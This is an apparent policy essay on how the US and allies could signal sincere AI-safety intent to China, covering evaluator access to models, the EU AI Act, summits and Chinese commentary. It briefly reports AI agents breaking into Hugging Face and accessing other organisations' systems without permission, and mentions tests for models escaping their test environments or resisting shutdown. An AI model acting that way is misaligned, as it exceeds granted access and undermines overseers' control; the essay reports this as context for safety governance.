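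The Chinese warning was right that the tool secretly reported on its users. But "backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a system, and The Decoder's account describes nothing that let Anthropic take control of anyone's computer. The e-commerce company Alibaba banned its staff from using the tool. Anthropic had earlier accused Alibaba of running the largest known distillation attack on its models, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026).

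Outsiders were able to find the hidden code because that part of Claude Code runs on the user's computer, but the Claude models run on servers that Chinese evaluators can't inspect. The episode also gives those evaluators reason to worry about any test over the internet, since a company that can recognise Chinese users could in principle give them a tamer version of the model. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but a testing agreement would need a way to rule it out.

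### Official tests with the safeguards off

Chinese evaluators would learn much more from the kind of access CAISI already has. With the outer safeguards off, they could measure what a model can do, not just what the company lets customers do with it. A developer could also let them read the model's written reasoning, or retrain a copy on the developer's servers to test how easily the safeguards can be removed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* classes both such retraining and limited views of a model's internal signals as grey-box access.

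The risks are also more serious, because an unfiltered model that is good at hacking could write working attacks for its testers. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that audits which find flaws in very capable models may also reveal ways to misuse them, and suggests security clearances for auditors with deep access. Chinese officials could hardly get an American clearance, so the two governments would have to limit what the evaluators tested and let American staff watch the tests.

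For these reasons, even a US government sincerely worried about AI might refuse to let Chinese officials test how well an unfiltered model can hack, so China should not treat a refusal as strong evidence of insincerity. It would be harder to justify refusing tests of whether a model obeys its operators or tries to escape its test environment, because those tests would give the visitors much less that they could use as a weapon.

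### Supervised tests in a secure facility

Evaluators can answer some questions only with access to a model's internal workings, known as white-box access. It lets them trace how the model arrives at an answer, use its internal signals to search for inputs that break its safeguards, and retrain it freely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that rigorous audits need white-box access, and suggests protecting the developer's secrets with technical restrictions, secure research sites and legal penalties for leaks.

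Evaluators could work under the "de facto white-box" arrangement described in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), which lets them run any process they like on a model but not copy its weights. The Chinese team would bring its test programs to an American site and leave with only the results.

Theft of the weights would be a disaster for the developer, since nobody could get them back, but frontier models are large enough to be difficult to smuggle out. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, or about 320 gigabytes at one byte each. If the host let visitors take out 10 megabytes of results a day, they would need almost 88 years to remove the whole model, even if they could hide pieces of it in every file. But a description of the model's design would fit into the first day's allowance, so the host would still have to inspect what left the building.

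Evaluators could also take a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. On a later visit, they could use it to check whether the company was still running the model they had tested. This would address the worry about tamer versions better than any test over the internet. But the host could close the site when it had something to hide, as Soviet officials did with the seismic stations.

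An American refusal would reveal almost nothing about American attitudes to China, because American developers rarely give even American auditors this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the internals of frontier models as highly limited and at the developer's discretion. Congress would probably have to establish such inspections at home before any president could offer them to China.

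### Tests by a third party

A third country or an independent laboratory could test American and Chinese models and report to both governments. Chinese officials would then not use the American models themselves, and the tester could keep dangerous details out of its reports.

Friendly governments already cooperate on testing. The American and British institutes have jointly tested a model before its release, and the international network of such institutes has published shared practices for evaluating AI, according to NIST. But China was not a member when the network launched in November 2024. Chinese officials are also unlikely to see UK AISI as neutral after it worked with its American counterpart, CAISI, to assess Kimi K3.

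China would have to trust the third party to choose the right tests. To reduce that problem, Chinese and American experts could each write half the tests, and the third party could run all of them on models from both countries. Chinese officials would still learn only what was in the report, but they would know what the third party had tested for.

Using a tester acceptable to both countries would expose American developers to less risk than any test run by Chinese officials, so agreeing to it would be a weaker signal. The lower risk would also give a government that feared accidents few grounds for refusing. If such a tester was available and the US still refused, China could reasonably treat that as some evidence for doubting its sincerity.

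### Does safety knowledge make models stronger?

The usual objection to sharing safety work is that much of it also makes models more capable. RAND gives two examples relevant to testing. A developer could use an evaluation of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Research on how models work internally, which scientists pursue largely for safety, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips.

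RAND also worries that safer models would encourage China to use AI in more military systems, where an improved but still unreliable model might start a crisis. The same is true of American models.

One reply is that Chinese researchers are skilled enough to discover most of these things themselves. RAND partly agrees but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. The American lead in released models is roughly three months, so this is a fair concern about techniques for building models. It applies less to testing, because a visiting evaluator learns what a model can do, which is much less useful to a rival than learning how to build it.

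The danger also depends on what is being tested. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* assesses four areas of research separately and warns in particular that tests for knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons involve sensitive information that could leak. The answer key to a good test on biological weapons might help someone build a weapon. A test of whether a model lies to its operators or resists being switched off contains no comparably dangerous information, and both countries want to know the result.

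RAND thinks the US is clearly ahead in technical work on safety but could also learn from China's experience with rules and procedures. When RAND wrote in January 2025, all three Chinese AI regulations in force required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how to design such a system.

### The least access that would be a costly signal

Named Chinese evaluators could be allowed to test released American models with the outer safeguards turned off and to publish what they find. This is probably the lowest level of access that a government seeking containment would regret granting.

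The right to publish test results matters most. CAISI has publicly reported that DeepSeek's models are easy to hijack, and Lutnick used its findings to argue against relying on foreign AI. If a Chinese institute published similar findings about Claude or GPT, American companies could lose customers to cheaper Chinese models. A government that mainly wanted American AI to win the market would therefore be reluctant to grant this right, while one that mainly feared accidents would have more reason to accept the embarrassment, because a second team of testers might find faults the first had missed.

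The US could also go first, at limited risk, by letting China test American models before China offers its own. The models would already be on sale, their weights would stay on the company's servers, and a cap on the number of exchanges would limit copying. The first tests could cover only whether models obey their operators, leaving out hacking and biology. If China gave nothing in return, the US would have lost some sales and a little secrecy, and could decline to repeat the offer.

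Chinese evaluators would need some assurance that they had the real model. They could ask both the unfiltered version and the public one harmless questions and look for systematic differences in the answers. This would make it risky for the company to supply a crude substitute, though it would not detect a carefully disguised one.

Politics is the biggest obstacle. The industry analyst Paul Triolo calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive". MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, advise keeping such access off the agenda. The government would also need the developers' agreement, since no law requires them to admit foreign evaluators.

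Making the offer would hurt any president politically, whatever the motive, so that damage would help China judge American intentions only if a sincere president had more to gain from being believed than an insincere one. A single test would also go out of date within months. China would learn more if the US promised the same access to each major model after its release, because a president who wanted to stop could do so with each new model.

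## What Europe, Britain and other allies could do

Letting Chinese evaluators test American models may be too unpopular in Washington for any president to offer it soon. Other Western governments have more freedom. Britain has already hosted Chinese officials at a summit on AI safety, and the European Union (EU) has a law that binds American frontier developers. But China mainly suspects the United States, and it may not treat a move by Britain or the EU as evidence of American intentions.

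China can learn about American intentions from an ally's move only if those intentions affected the move. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that the US is sincere. If Britain would be equally likely to invite Chinese evaluators to London whatever the US wanted, the invitation should leave China's estimate at 20%. But suppose Britain needed American consent, for instance because the models were American. If a sincere US government would be 50% likely to consent and one seeking containment 20% likely, the invitation should raise China's estimate to about 38%. So China can learn most about the US from allied moves that Washington could have stopped.

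### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The law presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control, hacking, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among the risks.

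These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The EU left the duties on frontier developers in place.

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, request access to models and evaluate them itself. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, while California can seek at most $1 million per violation. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the 'substantive enforcement' phase"), notes that the office can also order a model off the market. Its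 weak point is staff, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's models had accessed the systems of three other organisations without permission. The AI Office decided that the two companies had not volunteered enough information about these incidents.

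Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. It also exempts military and national security uses. A Chinese official worried about the Pentagon would therefore find the same gap in European law as in most of the American proposals.

The Act falls mostly on American companies because Europe has few frontier developers, the main one being Mistral in France. Experts consulted by the AI Office described frontier development as "concentrated overseas", according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. The Act is therefore a weak signal of European restraint, because even a European government that wanted to contain China would have had little reason to oppose a law that slowed mainly American firms, unless it was counting on those firms to keep China behind.

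The law has caused some friction with Washington. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned European governments against excessive regulation and against putting more pressure on American technology companies. That April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Trump later threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Much of this anger was about European rules on social media and competition, so nobody can say how much of it the AI Act caused. Still, the EU kept the frontier duties while amending the law, when it could easily have weakened them.

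Chinese coverage gives little sign that the Act has changed anyone's view of Western motives. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) is a neutral summary by the state news agency. Gao, writing for the business outlet Yicai, treats the new powers mainly as a compliance problem and notes that they cover non-EU companies. Xiao's essay on the US–China dialogue does not mention the Act. Three articles are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because CCTV wanted the US to prove that rules bind American companies, and a European law cannot show that the US government is willing to bind them.

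The Act may be better evidence that the EU applies its rules evenly. The first requests went to providers around the world, and the Act does not exempt open-weight models with systemic risk from the extra duties. A Chinese developer that offers such a model in Europe has the same obligations as OpenAI. If the AI Office investigated a Chinese company after investigating two American ones, China would find it harder to call the investigation containment.

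### Britain's invitation to Bletchley

In November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and invited China. He argued that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. The invitation was unpopular in his own party, and his predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote asking him to withdraw it. The timing was made worse by news in September that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China.

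China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and signed the Bletchley Declaration with the US, the EU and others. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. But on the second day, Sunak left China out of a smaller group of governments and companies that agreed on plans to test new models before release.

Sunak's invitation to China was a modest signal. He took political damage that a government hostile to China would probably have avoided, but he gave up no technology, and a government pursuing containment might also have wanted China to sign a declaration about dangerous AI. Leaving China out of the testing plans weakened the signal further, because testing was the part of the summit with practical consequences.

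Later meetings mostly narrowed the opening:

- At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement. The Chinese developer now called Z.ai did sign a set of voluntary commitments for companies.
- In November 2024, Britain, the US, the EU and others launched their network of AI safety institutes without China.
- In February 2025, China signed the declaration of the Paris summit, while Britain joined the US in refusing. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month.

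By July 2026 the British institute was testing Kimi K3 with its American counterpart. They had a good safety reason, but a Chinese observer who remembered Bletchley could fairly conclude that Britain had gone from inviting China to discuss the tests to running them on Chinese models with the US.

A lasting result of the Bletchley summit is the international scientific report on AI safety that the governments there backed. China later nominated an expert to the report's advisory panel, and Xiao now recommends its risk categories as a framework for the US–China dialogue, though without mentioning Britain's part in the report. China seems to have found the report useful without changing its view of the West.

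Britain could reopen the question of Chinese participation by proposing that a Chinese institute observe the network's joint testing exercises. It has some standing to do this because it became the network's coordinator in December 2025, when the members also renamed the network to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. The US is also a member and could object, so if it agreed, China would learn something about American intentions as well as British ones.

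### Dutch machines and Pax Silica

The Netherlands has more power over Chinese AI than any other European country, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print circuits on chips. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML's most advanced machines are made nowhere else and have been barred from China since 2019. In March 2023 the Dutch government announced wider controls in a letter that named neither China nor ASML. The letter's aims included keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted military uses and preserving Dutch technological leadership. The second aim is close to what Chinese officials mean by containment.

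A US bill, the MATCH Act, would go further by pressing allies to match American controls or face American restrictions on their equipment. It would also cover the sale and servicing of ASML's older machines. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Dutch MPs then warned Congress directly, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten sought European support, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

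Dutch opposition to the bill is weak evidence of goodwill towards China. The machines in the bill account for about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue, so the Dutch government would have good reason to protect the sales whatever it thought of China. It also argues that the existing restrictions are enough, rather than offering to lift any. The Netherlands would make a sacrifice mainly if it kept selling after the bill became law and the United States retaliated. Dutch ministers have so far said that they would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

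*Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Chinese scholars who treat the dispute as proof that Washington pursues technological hegemony at its allies' expense. One of them says that the Netherlands tightened its earlier controls under American pressure. If Chinese officials think so too, they will give the Dutch little credit for resisting the new curbs and little independent blame for the earlier controls. But the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers reaffirmed their dialogue on export controls the day before Sjoerdsma spoke, so China does see some use in dealing with the Netherlands separately from the US.

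The Netherlands meanwhile moved closer to the US on supply chains when it joined Pax Silica on 23 June 2026. This US-led group coordinates chip and AI supply chains to reduce reliance on China. The European Commission joined the same day, and Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia were already members. Chinese officials therefore saw the Commission join a US-led technology group and, less than six weeks later, gain the power to fine American frontier developers.

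Reducing reliance on China isn't necessarily containment. A country can buy its minerals elsewhere without trying to slow Chinese growth, and the Chinese government itself discourages its developers from relying on American chips. But membership in Pax Silica makes it harder for an ally to present itself as a neutral host on AI safety. Members could reduce the damage by keeping safety testing out of Pax Silica, so that countries could take part in tests without joining a supply-chain group.

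### Joining the organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which gives China an international AI body of its own. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). No Western government appears among the founders named in published accounts.

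The World AI Cooperation Organization's stated aims are hard to object to. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists beneficial, safe and fair AI and respect for the UN Charter, and the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. But China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which draws on the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes the organization as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. Such an attempt would be hard to reconcile with China's support in Geneva for a leading UN role.

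Joining WAICO would be a stronger signal from a Western government than signing another declaration, because a government trying to hold China back would not want to lend authority to a Chinese-led institution. Joining would also have drawbacks for a sincere government. It would be in the minority in an organization that includes Russia and Belarus, and might find its name attached to rules it disliked. It would also annoy Washington, where Xiao says some people see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica.

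The closest precedent is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded as an alternative to Western-led lenders. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and an American official complained of Britain's "constant accommodation" of China. Germany, France and Italy followed within days. Britain's decision was good evidence that it wanted better relations with China at the time, but it did not commit later governments. In 2020, after American pressure, Britain decided to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. Britain's decision to join the bank also gave China no reason to think that the US had become friendlier, since Britain had acted against American wishes.

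Observing WAICO would be a smaller first step than joining. The signal would be weak, because a government that wanted to contain China might also send an observer to learn what China was planning. It would be stronger if the observer's government proposed something useful, such as a shared format for reporting AI accidents, and offered to use it at home. Full membership could wait until WAICO had published its voting rules and shown that its work on safety went beyond speeches. The main risk of waiting is that the founders will write those rules without Western members.

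### How much power allies have

The usual objection is that allies can't make the promise China cares about. The US controls Nvidia's chips and is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, so British or European restraint would leave most Western frontier development unaffected. If China slowed down because it trusted Britain, it would gain nothing if American developers carried on, even if Britain kept its word.

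This is largely right about training, but some allies control more than it suggests. The Netherlands can decide whether China gets ASML's machines, at least while the US allows it. The EU can demand access to American models sold in Europe, which the US government has no general legal power to do. In principle, the AI Office could use that access to test American and Chinese models in the same way and publish comparable results, leaving out anything dangerous or commercially secret. China would then have information about American models from a regulator the US government does not control.

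The EU's dependence on those models limits this power. A developer could withdraw from Europe rather than comply, and the American order on Anthropic's models in June covered Europeans as well as Chinese users. Even the EU's cybersecurity agency needed an offer of access from Anthropic to examine its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, the Commission's technology chief said that models with strong hacking abilities must be safe and that Europeans must have access to them. These two goals will conflict if strict enforcement causes Europe to lose the models.

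Hosting meetings requires less power. Xiao wants them held in third countries because Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet and worry that taking part could make later travel harder. An allied government could promise visas and a secure building, and tell both delegations in advance what it would do with the results. This would be useful, though a weak signal. It would be a stronger one if American officials came or let American models be tested there.

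Allies can also separate safety work from export controls more easily than the US, where the Commerce Department houses both the AI testing centre and BIS, the bureau that runs export controls. In Britain, the AI Security Institute belongs to the science ministry, while the business ministry handles export licences. In the EU, national governments issue the licences. The separation would be more convincing if the British institute and the EU's AI Office promised not to pass test results to export control officials. Britain would need the same promise from the American centre before the two tested another Chinese model together.

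The last advantage is that EU law is hard to reverse. No single European leader can revoke the AI Act as Trump revoked Biden's order, because changing it takes the Commission, the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments. They can still agree to loosen it, as they did with the 2026 postponement, less than two years after the Act entered into force. British law is easier to change, since a government with a majority in Parliament can usually repeal its predecessor's laws.

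Britain could offer a signal that the EU can't, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. A British law that limited the training of these models as well as their release would risk driving DeepMind's work abroad, and Britain would lose jobs and influence if that happened. China could see that sacrifice. Google would probably ask the US government to stop the law, and if it declined to intervene, China would also learn something about American intentions.

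## How Chinese officials and experts have read American moves

All of these signals depend on people in China reading them as intended. Chinese officials and commentators reacted to many American moves in 2026, but none of those moves was a costly signal from the US government, so the reactions are indirect evidence of how one would be received. The people reacting also had very different reasons for speaking.

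| Who speaks | What their words are evidence of | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries | The government's position | They are also bargaining |
| *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal | What the Party wants its officials to think | It deals in general lines, not particular talks |
| State newspapers | The views the Party accepts in public | They choose scholars who agree with them |
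| Policy scholars | Expert opinion, sometimes close to government | They rarely dissent openly, and some write for foreign readers |
| AI scientists and companies | The views of people who would carry out an agreement | There is less public material from them on American motives |
| Technology media | What engineers and investors read | Editors avoid sensitive subjects |

### What the ministries object to

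China's Commerce Ministry made the charge of "AI hegemonism" in a statement on 27 July 2026, after American officials had threatened to sanction Chinese developers for distillation. Xinhua published the text in *商务部回应美宣称拟对中国人工智能企业开展调查并实施制裁* (2026) ("Commerce Ministry responds to US plan to investigate and sanction Chinese AI companies"). The ministry said the distillation accusation ignored the fact that Chinese and American models had come out at nearly the same time and that some Chinese models were already ahead. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and called the threat a double standard.

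With this charge, the ministry was objecting to punishment for Chinese companies, not to a proposal to limit dangerous models, and the same statement asked for more dialogue on AI. It responded the same way in October, when the US ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. The ministry called the order an abuse of administrative power to suppress Chinese companies, then urged the US to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

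Two Chinese ministries responded to the November chip rule the day after BIS announced it. The Foreign Ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (the use of American law to control what happens abroad), and said it went against understandings between the two countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi. It threatened countermeasures if the US persisted, but also asked to return to consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Xi met Trump two days later as planned.

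Such statements are the best evidence of the government's position but poor evidence of its beliefs, since any trade ministry would protest against rules that hurt its companies. It may be more informative that the government doesn't call AI safety a pretext in any of these four statements. In the October and November ones, it objects to a different American argument, complaining that the US stretches the idea of national security too far.

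### Loss of control in the Party's journal

On 16 November, *Qiushi* published an unusually stark warning by Qing (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

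The essay then blames "certain countries" for repeated export controls and for small clubs that bypass the United Nations. It says both have steadily reduced trust between the major powers and delayed cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. The journal put the essay online on the morning of 16 November, Beijing time, before BIS announced its chip rule in Washington, so the complaint was not a reaction to that rule.

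I would give this essay, published in the Party's own journal, more weight than any of the ministry statements as evidence of whether Chinese leaders take the danger seriously. Its main readers are Party officials, so its warnings are unlikely to be an attempt to win concessions from the US. The nuclear cases suggested that a concession works best when the other side has fears of its own, and the essay expresses such a fear.

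But the essay's proposals are much more cautious than its warning. It recommends building trust by starting with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and does not list frontier model testing among them. Its other concern is who benefits from AI. It cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital, an imbalance that an American limit on American developers would not address.

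An earlier commentary on the journal's website, Zhong (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), criticised the US for caring too little about safety. It called the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Hugging Face an example of what can happen when a country leaves AI to the market. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the idea that American safety policy is a weapon against China, since it says the US has hardly any such policy. A binding American law would directly address the complaint.

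### Xiao Qian's conditions

Xiao's 3 September article is probably the most useful for an American official, because in it she says what would help. In April, she had argued in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that the US had moved from AI safety towards strategic competition, and that slowing its competitors was becoming as important to it as staying ahead. She asked how to stop "security narratives from becoming tools of exclusion".

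In September, Xiao said the US government wanted to discuss shared risks while it was adding restrictions on China, including some on humanoid robots and power equipment. She thinks the obstacles to progress are more political than technical, and that official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence. She says it would help to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, to treat AI developments less often as rivalry, and to protect regular contact between experts.

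Xiao does not ask the US to lift the existing chip controls. If a well-connected Chinese scholar thinks talks could make progress with those controls in place, China may not make every agreement conditional on relief from them. But Xiao was writing in English and had reason to ask for things an American reader might grant. Her conditions are also not strict requirements for a meeting, since the two presidents met even though the November rule had broken the first one.

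Her proposals for early cooperation include contact points for AI emergencies and work against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. Huang (2026), an assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, is more pessimistic in *高市早苗顶回特朗普的一句话, 暴露美安全叙事最心虚的一环* ("Takaichi's retort to Trump exposes the weakest link in the American safety story"). Huang expects only voluntary arrangements, such as exchanges between scientists and reports of misuse or unusual incidents. Verifying stronger arrangements would be difficult and would raise questions of technological sovereignty.

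Even a US government bent on containment would accept nearly everything on these lists. Chinese experts seem to have adapted to distrust by proposing cooperation that requires little trust.

### Reactions to the September slowdown calls

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging leading developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. The Chinese news site Guancha stressed the conditions he attached in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* ("Whether or not AI hits the brakes, China gets dragged in", 2026). It reported that Amodei wanted any slowdown, at least in the near term, to protect the lead of the US and its allies, and that he wanted tighter restrictions on chips, distillation and access to model weights to stop China from closing the gap.

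State newspapers responded within days. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" really meant to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A longer article, Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), focused more on money. It argued that a company that believed in slowing down would do so, and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion and had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service. One scholar it quoted said the leading companies wanted to move "from racers to rule-setters".

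Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was milder. He said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, but he did not say that the fears were invented.

Some commentators thought Amodei was sincere about the dangers of AI. In *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to turn the frontier slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI"), Hu (2026), a former editor of Global Times, believed that Amodei wanted to reduce the danger, but noted that Amodei had also said openly that he wanted to hold China back. Huang similarly said that Amodei and Altman had always believed AI could escape human control, and had concluded that people like themselves should be in charge of it.

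Others saw the proposal for a common slowdown as a trap. Li (2026), in *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* ("Behind America's AI slowdown fight, another Hongmen banquet for China"), compared it to a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser plotted to kill the guest. Li argued that if China joined, American standards for testing models and monitoring computing power might become the international rules and limit China's ability to catch up. If it refused, Americans would accuse it of shirking responsibility for safety. Li also gave each company a commercial motive, saying, for example, that OpenAI needed time to earn back its investments and Musk's xAI needed time to catch up.

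Commentators found sincerity, commercial interest and a trap, often in the same essay. Their suspicion that the proposal was aimed at China had a basis, because a slowdown that goes only as far as the American lead allows is close to the freeze described earlier, which a government seeking containment would gladly accept.

Hu's reading poses the biggest problem for the theory of costly signals, because it allows that an American can sincerely both fear AI and want to contain China. Proof that the fear is sincere will not reassure someone who holds this view. To do that, the US has to give up part of its lead over China, which is why Chinese commentators paid so much attention to Amodei's conditions. Li's worry would be easier to address. If Chinese experts wrote half of the tests, as a third-party arrangement could allow, American standards would not automatically become everyone's.

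### What Chinese technology media tell their readers

Chinese technology sites had presented Amodei differently earlier in the year. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, studied 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about very advanced AI: *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, *AI 2027* and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, looked at how the sources presented each essay and whether they mentioned US-China rivalry.

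He found that 85% of the sources took no position on the essay's content. Many passed on the warnings with some urgency, and one popular account called Amodei "gentle and elegant". Coverage of *AI 2027* and of Amodei's essay probably had over a million readers.

Only 43% of the sources mentioned US–China competition, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The figure was 18% for Amodei's essay. The financial site Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of that essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks writers and editors probably made most of these cuts without instructions from the state, and partly because their readers were more interested in technology than geopolitics.

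This coverage is good evidence that not everyone in China treats Western safety arguments as a plot, but it is weaker evidence of trust. A neutral summary doesn't show that its writer believed the author, and many readers saw a version without the passages most likely to make them suspicious. State-linked outlets barely covered the essays. When state newspapers took up Amodei's September essay, they focused mainly on its passages about China.

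The contrast suggests that American safety arguments get a fairer hearing in China when they are not paired with demands for tighter chip controls. It does not establish this, because the outlets differed as well as the texts.

Another case was Anthropic's decision to postpone the main training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Phoenix Tech's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026) ("Anthropic puts the brakes on AI") gave a mostly factual account. It reported that the company had moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and that smaller research projects would continue. It also quoted an American critic who thought the company's precautions were too weak. InfoQ's *“真希望谷歌把他们碾碎”* ("I really hope Google crushes them", 2026) called the slowdown a show that nobody believed and quoted scornful comments from social media.

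If the delay holds up the finished model by six weeks, it uses up about 45% of the 93-day American lead. In September, a Chinese industry expert told Global Times that "no company will actually slow down". Anthropic has now slowed down on at least one model, though a company's decision is weak evidence about the US government.

Chinese scientists and companies have been clearer about their concerns over the technology than about their views of American motives. Xiao notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment. In April the Chinese academics Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined a panel on threats to human survival hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. They would probably have stayed away if they thought the whole subject was an American trick.

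### How a signal can fail on arrival

China might attribute a real sacrifice to US domestic politics. The closest case is Fan (2026), *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月* ("Anthropic postpones pre-training of its next AI model to January"), a short report that says the company made the decision as Democrats were regaining control of Congress. Li had also connected the September debate to the midterm elections and to voters' anger about electricity bills. Both cases concern companies. There appears to be no documented case of Chinese officials dismissing a costly signal from the US government in this way, mainly because there has been no such signal.

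China could also read restraint as weakness. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes several experts who read the September calls this way. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that American companies wanted their rivals to slow down because they were struggling to keep their lead. Another expert called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them a decisive advantage. A few months earlier, some Chinese commentators had explained the US government's request for AI talks in the same way. None of these American moves was a costly signal from the government either, but the reactions show how readily restraint is interpreted as weakness. That interpretation is dangerous because a country that thinks its rival is weakening has more reason to race.

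The experts in Qi's article see containment both in the companies' call to slow down and in American officials' refusal to slow down. Anyone who expects a government pursuing containment to do both can't learn its intentions from either. No signal would convince a reader who really thought this way, though the article may reflect the newspaper's choice of experts more than the views of Chinese experts in general.

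A third, well-documented danger is that another agency's actions overshadow the signal. On 8 September, 12 days before the first session of the AI dialogue, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Commerce Ministry treated the three agencies as carrying out a single American policy. It replied the next day that China was willing to hold constructive, professional talks but would retaliate if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Yicai's *商务部回应美方所谓AI蒸馏指控* (2026) ("Commerce Ministry responds to US allegations of AI distillation") prints the full reply, most of which is about the accusation.

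The dialogue went ahead despite the accusation. But agreeing to talk was already a weak signal, and the agencies gave Chinese officials something else to discuss. The November chip rule had a similar effect but is a worse example, because the Treasury was involved in both the rule and the talks.

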